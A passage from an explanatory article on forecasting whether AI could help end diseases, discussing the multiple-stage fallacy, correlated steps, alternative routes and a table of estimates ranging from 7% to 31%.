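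Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has criticised long chains like this one as examples of the "multiple-stage fallacy". He cited a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Splitting any outcome into many hurdles makes it look unlikely, especially if the forecaster forgets that a candidate who clears the first three is probably stronger than anyone thought.

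The same mistake is possible here. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very good at biology or disappointing. Discovery and trials each have a 90% chance of success in the good case and a 10% chance in the bad case. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%, because the two steps tend to succeed or fail together. With 0.41 in place of 0.25, the chain gives 23%.

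The chain also leaves out routes that might work without powerful AI, such as an existing medicine or one of the antibodies already in prevention trials. If such a route has an independent 10% chance of success, the total rises from 23% to about 31% (1 − 0.77 × 0.9).

| Version of the calculation | Total chance |
|---|---|
| Every step 10 points less likely | 7% |
| Original chain | 14% |
| Discovery and trials tend to succeed together | 23% |
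| The same, plus another route with a 10% chance | 31% |
| Original chain with every step 10 points more likely | 26% |

Reasonable choices therefore give answers from 7% to 31%. The correction for steps that succeed together should be smaller for trials than for discovery, since even with a brilliant drug, a trial must wait for people to age. Forecasters can also leave out hurdles, such as paying for a large prevention trial or building factories, which makes the total too high.

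Amodei named four groups of diseases. If each had a 31% chance of being ended and the outcomes were independent, the chance of ending all four would be 0.31⁴, or about 1%, and the chance of ending at least one would be 77%. If all four depended on the same breakthrough, both chances would be 31%.
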